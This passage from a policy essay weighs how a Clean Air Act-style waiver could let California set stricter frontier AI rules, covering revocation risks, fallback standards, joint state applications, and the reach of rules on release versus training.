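The Trump administration has opposed state frontier AI bills even where it had no formal power over them. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Under a waiver system, officials with the same views could refuse a state's request or not answer it. Even if they approved a rule, a later administration might try to revoke the approval, as happened with cars.

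Better drafting could prevent some of this. Besides setting a deadline with automatic approval, Congress could state when an agency may revoke a waiver. California argues that the Clean Air Act provides no process for revoking one, but the EPA did so anyway in 2019. An AI statute could also say that a waiver is not a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which would keep Congress from using that act to overturn waivers, as it did in 2025.

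California would still need something to fall back on if it lost a waiver. Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why the EPA Is Attacking California’s Clean Car Standards (Again)* points out that the state's older car standards could serve as a backstop if it lost its newest ones. An AI waiver could work the same way, so that if California lost permission to require audits before release, an earlier state rule requiring yearly audits would take effect again. However the law is drafted, a later Congress could repeal the whole arrangement, but a repeal would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

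### If California's rule becomes everyone's

An AI waiver would revive the complaint that one state sets rules for the whole country. The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, has made that complaint about cars. A waiver that named one state would also invite a constitutional challenge. *Shelby County to Clean Air Act* (2024), a law review article, discusses the challenge that seventeen states brought over cars and lost.

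Congress could reduce both problems by letting any group of states apply together for a single stricter standard. New York and Illinois would then help write the rule instead of choosing whether to copy California's. Companies would still face only two standards. But states with different priorities might take a long time to agree, and a state outside the group would still have no vote on a rule that affected its residents.

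How far a state's rule reaches beyond its borders depends on whether it regulates a model's release or its training. Companies can release a product in one place and hold it back in another. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* gives the example of Apple, which delayed its Siri AI in the European Union. A rule on training can't be confined to one state in the same way. If California required developers to remove certain virology data before training, its standard would in practice be the only one.

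Limiting the rule to releases in California does not fully solve the problem. A company could release a model in 49 states immediately and in California six weeks later, after the audit. During those weeks, someone in Nevada could use the unaudited model to help make a virus, which would endanger Californians as much as if their state had no rule. A cleaner car reduces smog in Los Angeles whatever people drive in Houston, but an audit does little for Californians unless it changes what the company does everywhere.

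Supporters of a waiver can reply that a state's national influence is sometimes desirable. If an audit finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it for every customer, people in Texas benefit without paying for a second audit. Fu and Phillips-Robins conclude that Congress has good reason to restrain an outlier state only when its rule is both flawed and likely to become the national standard. A rule on training will often meet the second condition, so the dispute would be about whether the rule is flawed. Section 209(b) keeps the EPA from refusing a waiver just because it thinks California's policy is unwise. An AI waiver might need to let the agency weigh a rule's costs and benefits for the whole country, but that would also give a hostile administration its easiest ground for refusal.
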